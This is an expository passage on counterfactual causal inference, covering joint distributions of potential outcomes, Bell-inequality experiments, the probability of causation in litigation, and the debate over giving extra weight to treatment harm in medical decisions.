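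His earlier method gives the same answers as the new one for all the usual quantities, including the probability of benefit, but can differ on unusual combinations. One such combination is that an untreated patient would have recovered if treated and would also have stayed ill if treated. The new method gives this a probability of 0, while the earlier one gives 0.49 × 0.51, or about 25%, because it treats the two halves as separate statements about chances.

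Dawid suggested in 2000 that potential outcomes might be independent given all the relevant causes, and Robins and Greenland made a similar assumption. Gelman and Mikhaeil's *Russian roulette* (2024) also treats the outcomes of firing two different revolvers as independent.

The gene example is also a problem for Beckers. Among patients without variant A, the recovery rate is 50% in each arm, so his method implies that the treatment benefits 25% of them and harms another 25%. In fact, it makes no difference to any of them, since those with B always recover and those with C never do. Beckers considers taking the answer from the more detailed model but leaves this for future work. He points out that a more detailed deterministic model may not exist, and that nobody has decided how concepts such as "inflation" or "civil war" translate into finer ones, but neither problem arises in the gene example.

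### When the list of causes is incomplete

Beckers accepts that a causally complete model may be very hard to find, and that his method is useful only where someone can establish completeness. Completeness is easiest to establish for systems people have built, such as computer programs, and he has applied the method to large language models.

Medicine is much less favourable. In the blood-test example from the second section, half the patients have recovery rates of 90% with treatment and 10% without it, and the other half have rates of 8% and 32%. Independence within each group gives these results:

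| | Benefit | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% | 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% |
| Group B | 0.08 × 0.68 = 5.4% | 0.92 × 0.32 = 29.4% |
| All patients | 43.2% | 15.2% |

Without the blood test, researchers would have reported that 38.7% of patients benefit. That is too low, because the recovery rates in the two groups imply that at least 40% benefit under any coupling. Another test might change the 43.2% as well.

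Completeness is sometimes not enough for Beckers's method to apply. Suppose that two dials always show the same hidden number between 1 and 100, and that a model records only whether this number is at most 40. If it is, each dial has a 1 in 40 chance of showing 10, but if one dial shows 10, the other certainly does. By the same reasoning as for the gene, no realistic variable can account for this agreement as long as the model describes the number so coarsely.

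### Choosing how much two worlds share

Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, give axioms for a probability model of two or more worlds without selecting a coupling. Each world has its own set of possible events, and one probability distribution covers all the worlds together. Events in different worlds can be independent, *synchronised* (one happens exactly when the other does), or related to any degree in between.

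For a patient in the running example, a researcher could treat her genes as the same in the worlds with and without treatment, but the infections she catches afterwards as independent between the two. Pearl's model, by contrast, keeps all background factors the same in both worlds, and Lewis also favours worlds that resemble ours as closely as possible.

Counterfactuals in this theory need not involve an intervention. Suppose a student misses a revision class and fails the exam. One can ask whether she would have passed if someone had forced her to attend, or if she had happened to attend. The answers may differ, because students who attend by choice may be keener. The theory can express both questions, and Park and colleagues prove that potential outcomes and structural causal models are special cases of it.

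The axioms do not determine how much two worlds share, just as the axioms of probability do not determine whether a coin is fair. We can test a coin by tossing it many times, but nobody can observe the same patient in both worlds. A researcher who assumes that infections would have been independent between the two worlds therefore has to defend that assumption with what she knows about the disease.

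## What does quantum physics show about measurements that were not made?

No trial can contradict the claim that a patient has a definite outcome under each of two treatments, because any two recovery rates are consistent with some joint distribution of the two outcomes. The corresponding claim about measurements on certain pairs of particles can be tested, and experiments have shown that either it or another assumption that seems just as harmless is false.

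A physicist can measure the *spin* of a particle such as an electron along any axis, and the result is always "up" or "down". The measurement disturbs the particle, so nobody can find out afterwards what another axis would have shown. *Counterfactual definiteness*, a name that dates from a 1982 article by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, is the assumption that a measurement that was not made would also have had a definite result. In the Neyman-Rubin notation, the axis is the treatment x and the spin is the outcome Y, so the assumption is that Y(x) exists for every axis, although only one of these values appears in the data.

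Physicists can prepare two particles in an *entangled* state, in which measurements along the same axis always give opposite results, however far apart the particles are. Albert Einstein thought the particles must carry these results with them from their common source, and Niels Bohr disagreed. Neither seems to have realised that an experiment could provide evidence on the question, as the physicist John Bell showed in 1964.

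### A proof from epidemiology

*A proof of Bell's inequality in quantum mechanics using causal interactions* (Robins, VanderWeele and Gill, 2012) derives Bell's result with potential outcomes. Each unit is a pair of entangled particles, and each particle is measured once, at one of three angles labelled 0, 1 and 2. Y₁(x₁, x₂) and Y₂(x₁, x₂) are the results for particles 1 and 2 when particle 1 is measured at angle x₁ and particle 2 at angle x₂.

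The proof assumes that all these outcomes exist and that neither particle's result depends on the angle chosen for the other:

Y₁(x₁, x₂) = Y₁(x₁) and Y₂(x₁, x₂) = Y₂(x₂)

Physicists call this independence *locality*. In SUTVA, it is the requirement of no interference between units.

Now suppose some pair of particles would give the same result at angles (1, 2), where particle 1's angle is listed first, but opposite results at (0, 2), (1, 0) and (0, 0).

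1. Since the results agree at angles 1 and 2, Y₁(1) = Y₂(2). Let both be "up".
2. The results differ at angles 0 and 2, and Y₂(2) is "up", so Y₁(0) is "down".
3. The results differ at angles 1 and 0, and Y₁(1) is "up", so Y₂(0) is "down".
4. Then Y₁(0) and Y₂(0) are both "down", so the results agree at angles 0 and 0, which contradicts the supposition.

If both results in step 1 are "down", the same argument works with the words exchanged. So every pair that would agree at angles 1 and 2 would also agree in at least one of the other three cases, and therefore

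P(agree at 1, 2) ≤ P(agree at 0, 2) + P(agree at 1, 0) + P(agree at 0, 0)

According to quantum theory, two entangled particles agree with probability sin²(Δ/2), where Δ is the angle between the two axes. Let angle 1 be −60 degrees, angle 0 be 0 degrees and angle 2 be 60 degrees:

| Particle 1 | Particle 2 | Angle between them | Probability of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| −60° | 60° | 120° | 0.75 |
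| 0° | 60° | 60° | 0.25 |
| −60° | 0° | 60° | 0.25 |
| 0° | 0° | 0° | 0 |

The inequality allows at most 0.25 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.50 in the first row, but quantum theory gives 0.75. At least a quarter of the pairs (0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25) would therefore have to show the pattern that the proof rules out, by the same subtraction as in the gene-variant example of the previous section.

Stochastic potential outcomes lead to the same contradiction if the chances for one particle do not depend on the angle chosen for the other. A coupling then turns those chances into definite results, which must obey the inequality.

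This can happen with particles and not with patients because each pair of particles yields two results. Physicists therefore obtain a table of joint results for each combination of angles, and these tables may not all fit into one joint distribution. Arthur Fine proved in 1982 that, with two settings on each side, a single joint distribution of all four outcomes exists exactly when the data satisfy a set of Bell inequalities (cited in Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026, *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation*).

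### The experiments

Many experiments use this version with two settings, known as the *CHSH inequality* after its four authors. Let A₁ and A₂ be the potential results of one experimenter, traditionally Alice, and B₁ and B₂ those of the other, Bob. Each is +1 or −1. Then

A₁B₁ − A₁B₂ − A₂B₁ − A₂B₂ = A₁(B₁ − B₂) − A₂(B₁ + B₂)

B₁ and B₂ are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. The whole expression is therefore 2 or −2 for every pair, and its average lies between −2 and 2. Quantum theory allows averages up to 2√2, or about 2.83.

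Alain Aspect's group in France measured 2.697 in 1982, with photons and two measuring stations about 12 metres apart. *Three ways to find comfort with the Bell proof* (Gill, Helland and Jongejan, 2026) explains why this did not settle the matter. The settings stayed the same for long periods, so one station's setting could in principle have influenced the other's results. The group's next experiment switched settings quickly, but in a regular pattern to which the particles could in principle have adapted. The detectors also missed many photons. Robins and his co-authors compared the missed photons to data that are not missing at random. If the hidden outcomes also affect which pairs the detectors catch, the recorded pairs can violate the inequality even though all pairs together obey it.

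From 2015 on, four teams closed these loopholes together:

| Team | Particles | Distance | Probability of such a violation if outcomes are definite and local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delft, 2015 | Spins in diamond | 1,280 m | 0.039 |
| Vienna, 2015 | Photons | 58 m | 3.74 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Boulder, 2015 | Photons | 185 m | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Munich, 2017 | Rubidium atoms | 398 m | 2.57 × 10⁻⁹ |

In Delft, two diamonds 1,280 metres apart each emitted a photon entangled with a spin inside the diamond, and the photons met at a device between the two sites. The device signalled when the spins had become entangled, and the team counted every trial with that signal, which removed the problem of missed particles. Light takes about four millionths of a second to travel between the sites, and each site chose a setting and recorded a result before a signal from the other could arrive.

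The Vienna and Boulder teams still lost photons on the way, so they used an inequality that can work when detectors catch little more than two thirds of the particles, whereas a standard CHSH test needs about 83%. *Significant-loophole-free test of Bell's theorem with entangled photons* (2015) reports the Vienna result as 11.5 standard deviations. The Munich figure is too optimistic, and Gill and his co-authors put the correct probability at about 7%. The case against definite local outcomes therefore rests mainly on the two experiments with photons.

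One remaining loophole is that something in the distant past could have determined both the particles' properties and the experimenters' choices of setting, which could produce any correlation. *A strong loophole-free test of local realism* (2015), the Boulder paper, acknowledges that no experiment can close this loophole in principle, although distance rules out many ways of exploiting it. The Delft team holds that its design closed the loophole, but the Munich team disagrees.

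### Three assumptions, at least one of them false

The argument assumes locality, definite outcomes for measurements that were not made, and measurement settings that are independent of those outcomes. Anyone who accepts the experimental results has to reject at least one of these assumptions.

A person can keep definite outcomes and reject locality. Y₁(x₁, x₂) then exists for every combination of angles, but the angle chosen for one particle affects the result for the other. Robins and his co-authors stress that the experiments do not rule this out. *Bohmian mechanics*, which the physicist David Bohm published in 1952, is a fully developed theory of this kind. As Banerjee, Laverick and Wiseman (2026) explain in *Counterfactual quantum measurements*, a hidden variable in this theory fixes both results for every pair of settings, so all the potential outcomes in a Bell experiment have a joint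 distribution. The theory requires an influence that travels faster than light, though nobody can use it to send a message.

The influence would have to come from the distant setting, not the distant result. Ringbauer, Giarmatzi and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental Test of Nonlocal Causality*, tested whether Alice's result might affect Bob's. They forced Alice's result with a polariser and checked whether Bob's results changed. Forcing her result would have to shift his probabilities by about 41 percentage points to explain the largest violation that quantum theory allows, but the observed shift was at most about 2 points. In a second test, with three settings on each side, models in which her result influences his, however strongly, cannot give a value above 4, and the team measured 5.16. Both tests assume that the detected photons were representative.

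Others keep locality and give up definite outcomes. On a view often attributed to Bohr's Copenhagen school, quantum theory predicts what happens without counterfactual outcomes, so the question of whether measuring one particle affected the other has no answer. Robins and his co-authors conclude that anyone who wants to keep locality must take this position. In *Statistics, Causality and Bell's Theorem*, Gill (2012) also argued for keeping locality and giving up realism, his name for the assumption of definite outcomes.

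By 2026 Gill had come to see this choice as a false dichotomy. In his later work, Bell assumed only that each result depends on the local setting and on whatever the particles share from their past, and one can construct definite outcomes mathematically from that assumption. So anyone who rejects definite outcomes must also reject Bell's idea of how causes work. Gill rejects it and accepts that some events have well-defined probabilities but no mechanism that explains why one result occurred and not the other.

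The last option is to deny that the settings are independent of the outcomes. In a medical trial, this would mean that the lottery favoured patients who would respond in a certain way, however carefully the researchers ran it. Gill objects that such a theory can explain any result and that science cannot proceed without assuming independence. His co-author Bart Jongejan nevertheless proposes a model in which the joint distribution of two hidden variables depends on both settings, which he argues involves no conspiracy.

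### Probabilities for a measurement that nobody made

Counterfactual questions can be answered without assuming that measurements that were not made have definite outcomes. In an earlier paper, also called *Counterfactual quantum measurements*, Banerjee, Laverick and Wiseman (2025) answer them with probabilities from ordinary quantum theory. They adapt David Lewis's idea of the closest possible world by changing one measurement setting and keeping every other setting and recorded result that the change could not have influenced.

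Suppose Alice measures her particle vertically and gets "up". Bob, far away, measures his along a diagonal from lower left to upper right, and Alice does not know his result. What is the probability that she would have seen "right" if she had measured horizontally?

1. Bob's result stays the same, because Alice's choice could not have affected it.
2. Since Alice got "up", Bob's result was "lower left" with probability 0.854 and "upper right" with probability 0.146.
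3. If it was "lower left", a horizontal measurement by Alice would have given "right" with probability 0.854. If it was "upper right", the probability is 0.146.
4. The answer is 0.854 × 0.854 + 0.146 × 0.146 = 0.75.

Without the evidence from the actual measurement, the probability would be 0.50. Banerjee and her co-authors call the 0.75 a *supposability* to distinguish it from a probability that an experiment could measure directly. They never assume a joint distribution of Alice's two results. The same method applies to harder questions, such as what a different instrument would have recorded if it had replaced a detector that registered light from an atom at a certain moment.

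The answer depends on what is held fixed. If Bob had measured vertically, his result would have been "down" for certain, which gives no information about a horizontal measurement, so the supposability would be 0.50. Suresh, Frembs and Cavalcanti use another rule in *A Semantics for Counterfactuals in Quantum Causal Models* (2023), which follows Pearl and carries over only information about background noise. This example has no such noise, so by their rule the answer is 0.50 whatever Bob measured. Both rules agree with quantum theory about every actual measurement, so experiments cannot settle which is right. A researcher who asks what a patient's infections would have been without treatment faces the same choice about what the actual and counterfactual worlds share.

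### What follows for a medical trial

Bell's argument does not refute the table of potential outcomes for a drug. Patients are not entangled particles, and a table with two columns can always reproduce the two recovery rates. When one patient's treatment affects another's outcome, as with vaccination, infection explains the effect without any influence faster than light.

*A quantum experiment with joint exogeneity violation* (Wang and Zhang, 2025) describes the experiment that most resembles a medical trial. It examines the assumption that a lottery is independent of all the potential outcomes taken together, which is stronger than independence from each one separately. In the version that Wang (2026) presents, a lottery among three options determines how a device measures one of two entangled photons. The result corresponds to the treatment a patient actually takes. It determines how another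 device measures the second photon, and the result of that measurement is the outcome. If potential outcomes exist and the lottery is jointly independent of them, a certain sum of averages cannot exceed 3. Quantum theory allows 1 + 2√2, or about 3.83.

Wang and Zhang conclude that the joint independence fails, and that potential outcomes arise when treatment is assigned or afterward, rather than existing beforehand. This would support Dawid's objection to fatalism, but they limit the claim to cases where classical physics cannot give a complete description. Their definition of "existing" outcomes is also demanding. Banerjee and her co-authors pointed out in 2026 that even Bohmian mechanics does not satisfy it, because the hidden variable may rule out the treatment one wants to imagine.

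The separate independence holds in this experiment, and a trial needs nothing more to estimate an average effect, so the 28 points in the running example are unaffected. But Alexander Balke and Pearl derived limits on the average effect when patients do not follow their assignment, and *Experimental test of quantum causal influences* (2021) explains that the true effect can fall outside those limits if an entangled state influences both treatment and outcome. In a hospital, the common influence is something like the severity of an illness, and there is no reason to expect entanglement.

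Bell's theorem also does not decide whether Anna, who took the drug, has a definite outcome without it. If chance at the level of particles affects her recovery, someone who follows Gill may say that she has none, but in Bohmian mechanics she has one. The experiments do refute the idea that every unperformed experiment has a definite outcome as a matter of logic, and that it is therefore safe to assume one.

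Like Pearl's test of monotonicity, the quantum experiments count against Dawid's claim that nobody can assess a modelling assumption about counterfactuals. But they worked only because researchers could measure a result on each of two linked units, so they don't help determine how many people recover only if treated.

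## Can anyone say that a treatment caused one person's outcome?

In 2014 more than three thousand women began suing the drug company Pfizer in the United States, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. Dawid and Musio use the case to distinguish two things the women had to prove. *General causation* means that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and *specific causation* means that it caused a particular woman's diabetes. The court ruled for Pfizer. It was willing to consider general causation only for the highest dose, and it found no proof of specific causation in the two test cases.

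A trial gives direct evidence about general causation. Specific causation is harder to establish because we know that the woman took the drug and developed diabetes, but not whether she would have developed it without the drug. The unknown is her Y(0), given X = 1 and Y = 1, so the answer depends on the joint distribution of Y(0) and Y(1).

### From trial results to a range

The *probability of causation* is the probability that Y(0) = 0 for a person who received the treatment and had the outcome. In the running example, this is the probability that a treated patient who recovered would have stayed ill without the treatment.

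1. The target is P(Y(0) = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1).
2. By consistency, a treated patient's outcome is Y(1), so the target equals P(Y(0) = 0 | X = 1, Y(1) = 1).
3. If the fact that she took the treatment reveals nothing about her two potential outcomes, X = 1 drops out and leaves P(Y(0) = 0 | Y(1) = 1).
4. This is the share of patients who recover only if treated, divided by the share who recover if treated, or b / 0.49.
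5. The trial limits b to between 0.28 and 0.49, so the probability of causation lies between 57% and 100%.

For any two rates p₁ (treated) and p₀ (untreated), with the *risk ratio* RR = p₁/p₀, the limits are

max(0, 1 − 1/RR) ≤ probability of causation ≤ min(1, (1 − p₀)/p₁)

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, credit Robins and Greenland with deriving these limits and prove that narrowing them requires more data or assumptions.

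Whether someone can be treated like an average trial participant depends on who is judging. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) gives the example of Ann, who takes aspirin for a headache. Ann knows how bad her headache is, so she learns nothing new from her decision to take the aspirin. An onlooker may infer from that decision that the headache is severe, and in that case should not treat her like an average trial participant.

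### Why courts ask whether the risk doubled

In a lawsuit over a harmful exposure, Y = 1 means that the person has the disease. Civil courts usually require a claimant to show that the exposure "more likely than not" caused the disease, which means a probability of causation above 50%. The lower limit on this probability, 1 − 1/RR, exceeds 50% exactly when the risk ratio (RR) exceeds 2.

Schachtman Law (2011), a lawyer's blog, quotes a 1982 federal court ruling on swine flu vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. The court reasoned that if vaccination more than doubles the risk, a given case among vaccinated people is more likely than not due to the vaccine. A draft of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Torts* (2005) accepts this reasoning, provided that the studies of the risk found a real causal effect and measured it reliably, and that the claimant resembles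 the people studied in dose, exposure to other causes, and features such as age and health.

The reasoning is sound in that direction, but some lawyers also use it in reverse. According to Schachtman Law, the first edition of a US reference manual for judges, published in 1994, seemed to endorse a threshold of 2, and defence lawyers quickly adopted it as a requirement, so that a ratio below 2 would defeat the claim.

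Suppose 3 in 1,000 exposed people develop a disease, compared with 2 in 1,000 unexposed people. The risk ratio is 1.5, and the probability of causation lies between 33% and 100%. It is 33% if two of the three would have fallen ill anyway, and 100% if the exposure made all three ill and protected two others who would have fallen ill without it. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) cites Robins and Greenland for the conclusion that a ratio below 2 means only that we cannot be sure the probability exceeds 50%. A claimant with no other evidence may still lose, because she has the burden of proof, but the ratio does not show that the exposure probably did not harm her.

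### Disease that comes earlier

The reverse inference can fail even if the exposure protects nobody. Greenland and Robins's *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (1988) describes soldiers exposed to radiation in a nuclear test. Within 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, and 18 would have developed it without the exposure. The risk ratio is 1.33, so the usual formula gives 25%.

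If the radiation caused mutations in six soldiers and did nothing to the other 18, the probability of causation is 25%. But the radiation may instead have brought every case forward by five years, so that without it six of the soldiers would have fallen ill only after the 20 years were over. In that case it harmed all 24. Höfler explains that courts also count an exposure as a cause if the disease would otherwise have come later, so the probability of causation would be 100%. The data are the same in both cases, and a larger study would not show which one happened.

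Greenland and Robins conclude that a court applying a 50% rule to the 25% figure is biased against the claimant. Paying each patient in proportion to the probability, as the US senator Orrin Hatch proposed, does not help, because the payment would be either a quarter of the full amount or all of it. They add that the broader definition ignores how much time a person lost. A soldier killed by a machine gun ten seconds before a shell would have killed him counts as a full case. They therefore suggest estimating the years of healthy life lost, although this is easier for a whole group than for people who fell ill at a particular age.

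*Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose* (Greenland, 1999) calls equating the two quantities one of the most common errors that expert witnesses make, and reports that it has entered precedents and legislation. Not all courts make this error. *Causality and Association* (2007) finds American authority on both sides, and describes an Australian case, *Seltsam*, in which a claimant argued that asbestos had caused his kidney cancer although the ratio was below 2. The judgment held that a court must actually be persuaded and need not apply a numerical threshold.

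### What narrows the range

If the treatment prevents nobody's recovery, an assumption called monotonicity, b is 0.28 and the probability of causation is exactly 57%. For a harmful exposure, monotonicity means that the exposure protects nobody. The probability of causation then equals its lower limit, 1 − 1/RR, provided that we consider only whether the disease occurred within the study period, not when. Dawid and colleagues prefer not to rely on monotonicity because no data can confirm it.

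Records from ordinary practice can raise the lower limit on the probability of causation. In the earlier example of patients who choose their own treatment, 65% of those who choose the treatment recover with it, and 15% of the same group would have recovered without it. For a patient who chose the treatment and recovered, the probability of causation is therefore at least (0.65 − 0.15) / 0.65, or about 77%.

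Tian and Pearl give an extreme example, an invented lawsuit over the death of Mr A, who had chosen to take a drug. In a trial, 1.6% of patients die with the drug and 1.4% without it, which suggests the drug makes little difference. In ordinary practice, half the patients take the drug, and 0.2% of those who take it die, compared with 2.8% of those who don't.

1. Those who decline the drug are half of all patients, so their deaths amount to 1.4% of all patients.
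2. According to the trial, 1.4% of all patients would die if nobody took the drug.
3. The decliners account for all of these deaths, so nobody who chooses the drug would die without it.
4. Mr A chose the drug and died, so the drug killed him.

The trial alone would have put the lower limit at 12.5%. But this certainty depends on the exact death rates. If the trial had found a death rate of 1.5% without the drug, people who chose the drug would have died at a rate of 0.2% with or without it, and the range would be 0 to 100%. The argument also requires both studies to represent the same population. Tian and Pearl admit they contrived the numbers.

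Knowledge about the patient also changes the limits. For the two groups defined by a blood test in the second section, they are:

| What is known about the recovered patient | Probability of causation |
|---|---|
| Only the overall trial results (49% and 21%) | 57–100% |
| Results for each group, but not which group she is in | 82–100% |
| She is in group A (90% and 10%) | 89–100% |
| She is in group B (8% and 32%) | 0–100% |

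The range in the second row is narrower than in the first, even though nobody has tested the patient, because 92% of the treated patients who recover come from group A. The last row shows that a ratio above 2 in the whole population may be weak evidence about a particular person.

The statisticians David Freedman and Philip Stark argued that a court should look at people who share the claimant's characteristics. Tian and Pearl reply that describing the claimant in enough detail makes the probability of causation 0 or 1, and that lawmakers can hardly have meant this by "more probable than not". Tian and Pearl would use the most specific characteristics for which reliable data exist, so the answer can change whenever someone publishes a more detailed study.

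Knowing how a treatment works can lower the upper limit on the probability of causation. In Dawid and colleagues' example, 30% of people recover from a headache with aspirin and 12% without it, so the probability that aspirin caused the recovery of someone who took it is 60–100%. Suppose that aspirin works only through some change in the body, which occurs in 25% of people with aspirin and 2.5% without it. Of those with the change, 90% recover, and of those without it, 10%. Aspirin triggers the change in at most 25% of people, and at most 90% of people recover only with the change, so at most 22.5% (25% × 90%) recover because aspirin triggers it. At most another 0.25% (2.5% × 10%) recover because aspirin prevents the change. So at most 22.75% of people recover only with aspirin, and dividing by the 30% who recover with it lowers the upper limit to 76%. Multiplying these percentages assumes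 that how aspirin affects the change in a person is unrelated to how the change affects her headache.

### Where Dawid accepts counterfactuals

In 2000 Pearl challenged Dawid to express the question about the vanished headache without counterfactual language. The decision-theoretic approach cannot do this because it has no term for the outcome a recovered patient would have had under the other regime. Dawid and colleagues accept that for such questions there is "currently no alternative" to potential outcomes.

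Dawid accepts such questions but warns that the answers remain partly arbitrary, in part because somebody has to choose the comparison. If Ann had not taken two aspirins, she might have taken none, or three, or paracetamol instead. Juanita, the patient in Dawid and Musio's account of the Lipitor case, took 80 mg a day for three years and developed diabetes. One can compare this with taking no Lipitor, taking 40 mg a day, or stopping after two years, and whether the treatment caused her diabetes is a different question in each case.

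Somebody also has to decide what the actual and imagined worlds have in common, which Dawid and Musio call "a matter of imagination rather than science". For example, several American states sued tobacco companies for the extra health costs that resulted from hiding the dangers of smoking. If the companies had published what they knew, people might have smoked less, lived longer and cost the health services more. The states' claim makes sense only if people in the imagined world live exactly as long as they actually did but in better health, even though how long they live depends on what the companies did.

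Even after these choices, the trial data only narrow the probability of causation to a range. In the running example, it is 57% if one hidden number determines a patient's outcomes both with and without treatment, 79% if chance works independently in each case, and 100% if the two outcomes are as opposed as possible. Dawid and colleagues report the whole range rather than assume one of these relationships, so Dawid can use potential outcomes here without accepting that each patient's pair is fixed in advance. A range is hard for courts to use, and Dawid and colleagues sympathise with a judge who is told that the probability lies between 0.4 and 0.8.

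### Treating the same person again

In his proposed test with repeated headaches, Pearl interprets the probability that aspirin cured a person's past headache as the probability that it will help the same person next time. This assumes that the person's characteristics stay the same, which Pearl considers testable in principle. Tian and Pearl consider the assumption reasonable for machines and roughly true of patients, whose genes and physical features change little, but less plausible in economics. Dawid and Musio think that a person's potential outcomes usually vary from one occasion to the next, and that only their averages stay constant.

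Suppose that the patients in the running example fall ill again after the first treatment has worn off. The table follows those who recovered with treatment the first time:

| Population | Recover again if treated | Stay ill if untreated | Probability that treatment caused the first recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed responses, treatment harms nobody | 100% | 57% | 57% |
| Fixed responses, treatment harms 21% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
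| Everyone has a 49% chance if treated and 21% if not, each time | 49% | 79% | 57–100% |
| Blood-test groups A and B, with new chances each time | 83% | 88% | 82–100% |

Pearl is right that a single trial cannot distinguish the first two populations but withholding treatment at the second illness can. The share who then stay ill is the probability of causation. He is also right that the stability assumption has testable consequences, because if responses are fixed, everyone who recovered with treatment will recover with it again.

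That check fails in the last two populations. The 79% and the 88% correctly predict how often a patient will stay ill if untreated next time, but they equal the probability of causation for the first illness only if chance works independently in the actual and the imagined world. Repetition still helps in the fourth population because, like the blood test, it reveals that patients have different chances. It cannot narrow the range any further, since nobody can go through the first illness again without the treatment.

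## Should a decision depend on outcomes that never occur?

Some statisticians want doctors to choose treatments using the same joint probabilities that a court would use to decide whether a drug caused a past illness. In the running example, the decision-theoretic approach needs only the two recovery rates, 49% with the treatment and 21% without it. In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) argue that patients should also consider how likely the treatment is to benefit them and how likely it is to harm them.

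Mueller and Pearl imagine a drug that relieves pain for a while, and a trial in which 10% of patients die with it and 10% die without it. The drug may not affect anyone's survival, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. They expect every patient to accept the drug if it kills nobody, but if it kills 10%, they expect it to scare away patients who do not urgently need pain relief.

It is not obvious that a decision should depend on outcomes that never occur. A patient who cannot tell whether the drug would save her or kill her has a 10% risk of dying whether or not she takes it. If she cares only about survival and pain, she should take it, because it relieves pain. She has a reason to refuse only if she thinks dying from the drug is worse than dying for lack of it.

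### A heavier weight on harm

Some statisticians build that preference into a utility. Sarvet and Stensrud write in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (2023) that Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and Zhichao Jiang derived it from the maxim "first, do no harm". On their reading, a doctor who kills a patient by treating has done worse than one who lets a patient die by not treating.

Mueller and Pearl's article gives no exact rule, but other writers read the proposal as advice to treat a patient if

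probability of benefit > w × probability of harm

where w is the weight on harm. The probability of benefit minus the probability of harm always equals the average treatment effect, which is 0.28 in the running example. The rule therefore becomes

(w − 1) × probability of harm < 0.28

If w is 1, the left side is zero and the doctor treats whenever the average effect is positive. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern point out in *Quantifying Harm* (2022) that the ordinary comparison of recovery rates is this special case. If w is larger, the doctor may withhold a treatment that raises the recovery rate, but she will never give one that lowers it.

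The trial shows that the probability of harm is between 0 and 21%. With a weight below about 2.3, the doctor should treat at any probability in that range. With a weight of 3, she should treat only if the probability is below 14%, and the trial doesn't show whether it is.

The same algebra covers more elaborate preferences. Let G be the utility gained by treating someone who recovers only if treated, H the gain (normally negative) for someone who recovers only if untreated, A for someone who recovers either way, and N for someone who never recovers. If b is the probability of benefit, the expected gain from treatment is

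G·b + H·(b − 0.28) + A·(0.49 − b) + N·(0.79 − b)

The unknown b cancels exactly when G + H = A + N, a condition Ang Li and Pearl call *gain equality*. It holds for the patient who valued recovery at 100 points and the side effects at −10, because her G is 90, her H is −110, and her A and N are both −10. Her expected gain is 18 points whatever b is, the same as in the calculation from recovery rates alone. If harm instead counts three times as much as benefit, then G = 1, H = −3 and A = N = 0, and the expected gain is 0.84 − 2b, which no trial can determine.

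### Dawid and Senn's case against the proposal

Dawid and Senn call the proposal "dangerously misguided". Their main argument is that giving extra weight to harm either changes nothing or leads to more deaths. If doctors treat 1,000 patients like those in the running example, 490 recover, and if they treat nobody, 210 do. Without more information about individual patients, no policy achieves more than 490 recoveries. If there are too few doses for everyone, doctors should give them to the patients whose characteristics predict the largest average effect.

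Dawid and Senn then reanalyse Mueller and Pearl's main example. In a trial, 49% of men and 49% of women recover with a drug, and 21% of each recover without it. In a survey of ordinary practice, 70% of each sex choose the drug. 70% of men recover whether or not they chose it. Among women, 27% of those who chose it recover, compared with 70% of the others. From these figures, Mueller and Pearl calculate that the drug benefits 28% of women and harms none, but benefits 49% of men and harms 21%. They call the 21% "a serious cause for concern".

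The survey helps because it shows how people's choices relate to their responses. Take the men:

1. Men who chose the drug and recovered are 0.7 × 70% = 49% of all men.
2. In the trial, 49% of all men recover if everyone takes the drug. The men who would choose it account for all of these, so no man who would decline it recovers with it.
3. Men who declined the drug and recovered are 0.3 × 70% = 21% of all men.
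4. In the trial, 21% recover if nobody takes the drug, so no man who would choose it recovers without it.

The same steps for women complete the table:

| | Share of their sex | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who would choose it | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Men who would decline it | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Women who would choose it | 70% | 27% | 0% |
| Women who would decline it | 30% | 100% | 70% |

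Suppose a doctor gives harm a weight of 3. For men, 49% is less than 3 × 21% = 63%, so she treats none of them and 21% recover. If she compares recovery rates instead, she treats all of them and 49% recover. If she asks each man what he wants and does that, 70% recover. Mueller and Pearl also mention 70%, as the recovery rate doctors could achieve if someone found a marker for the men whom the drug kills, but in their own data a man's preference is already such a marker.

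The trial and survey data are also only just consistent with each other. In the survey, men who chose the drug and recovered make up 49% of all men, so the trial would have contradicted it if only 48% of men had recovered with the drug.

Mueller and Pearl presented the men as a case in which only a counterfactual analysis reveals the danger. In their *Rejoinder*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) answer that the comparison was uneven, because only the counterfactual analysis used the survey. They prove that the trial and survey data together show a positive probability of harm exactly when the same data show that the treatment lowers the recovery rate among either those who would choose it or those who would decline it. Someone who refuses to use joint probabilities will therefore detect harm in the same cases, and will also learn which patients to leave untreated.

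Dawid and Senn doubt that real data will often support either analysis. The trial and the survey must cover similar people, with the same share wanting the treatment, and the patient must resemble them too. They cite as a warning the TARGET study of osteoarthritis, in which some centres compared the drug lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen. The two parts had nearly identical protocols, but their patients differed considerably before treatment, and patients on lumiracoxib had different results in the two parts.

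### When a range is enough

Critics also complain that the probability of harm is almost never known exactly. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, reply that a doctor needs to know only whether it is above or below the threshold. Dawid and Senn had combined the 49% and the 21% with another survey, which they invented, and showed that the probability of harm could still be anywhere from 0 to 12%. But with their own weight of 3, the threshold is 14%, so the doctor should treat.

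In an example by Watson and Beckers, the trial and survey data show only that the probability of harm is at most 16%, which leaves the decision open. They then assume that the treatment lowers no patient's chance of recovery. This is weaker than monotonicity, because a patient whose chance rises from 21% to 49% may still fail to recover with the treatment when she would have recovered without it. Under this assumption, the probability of harm is at most 11.5%, and the doctor should treat.

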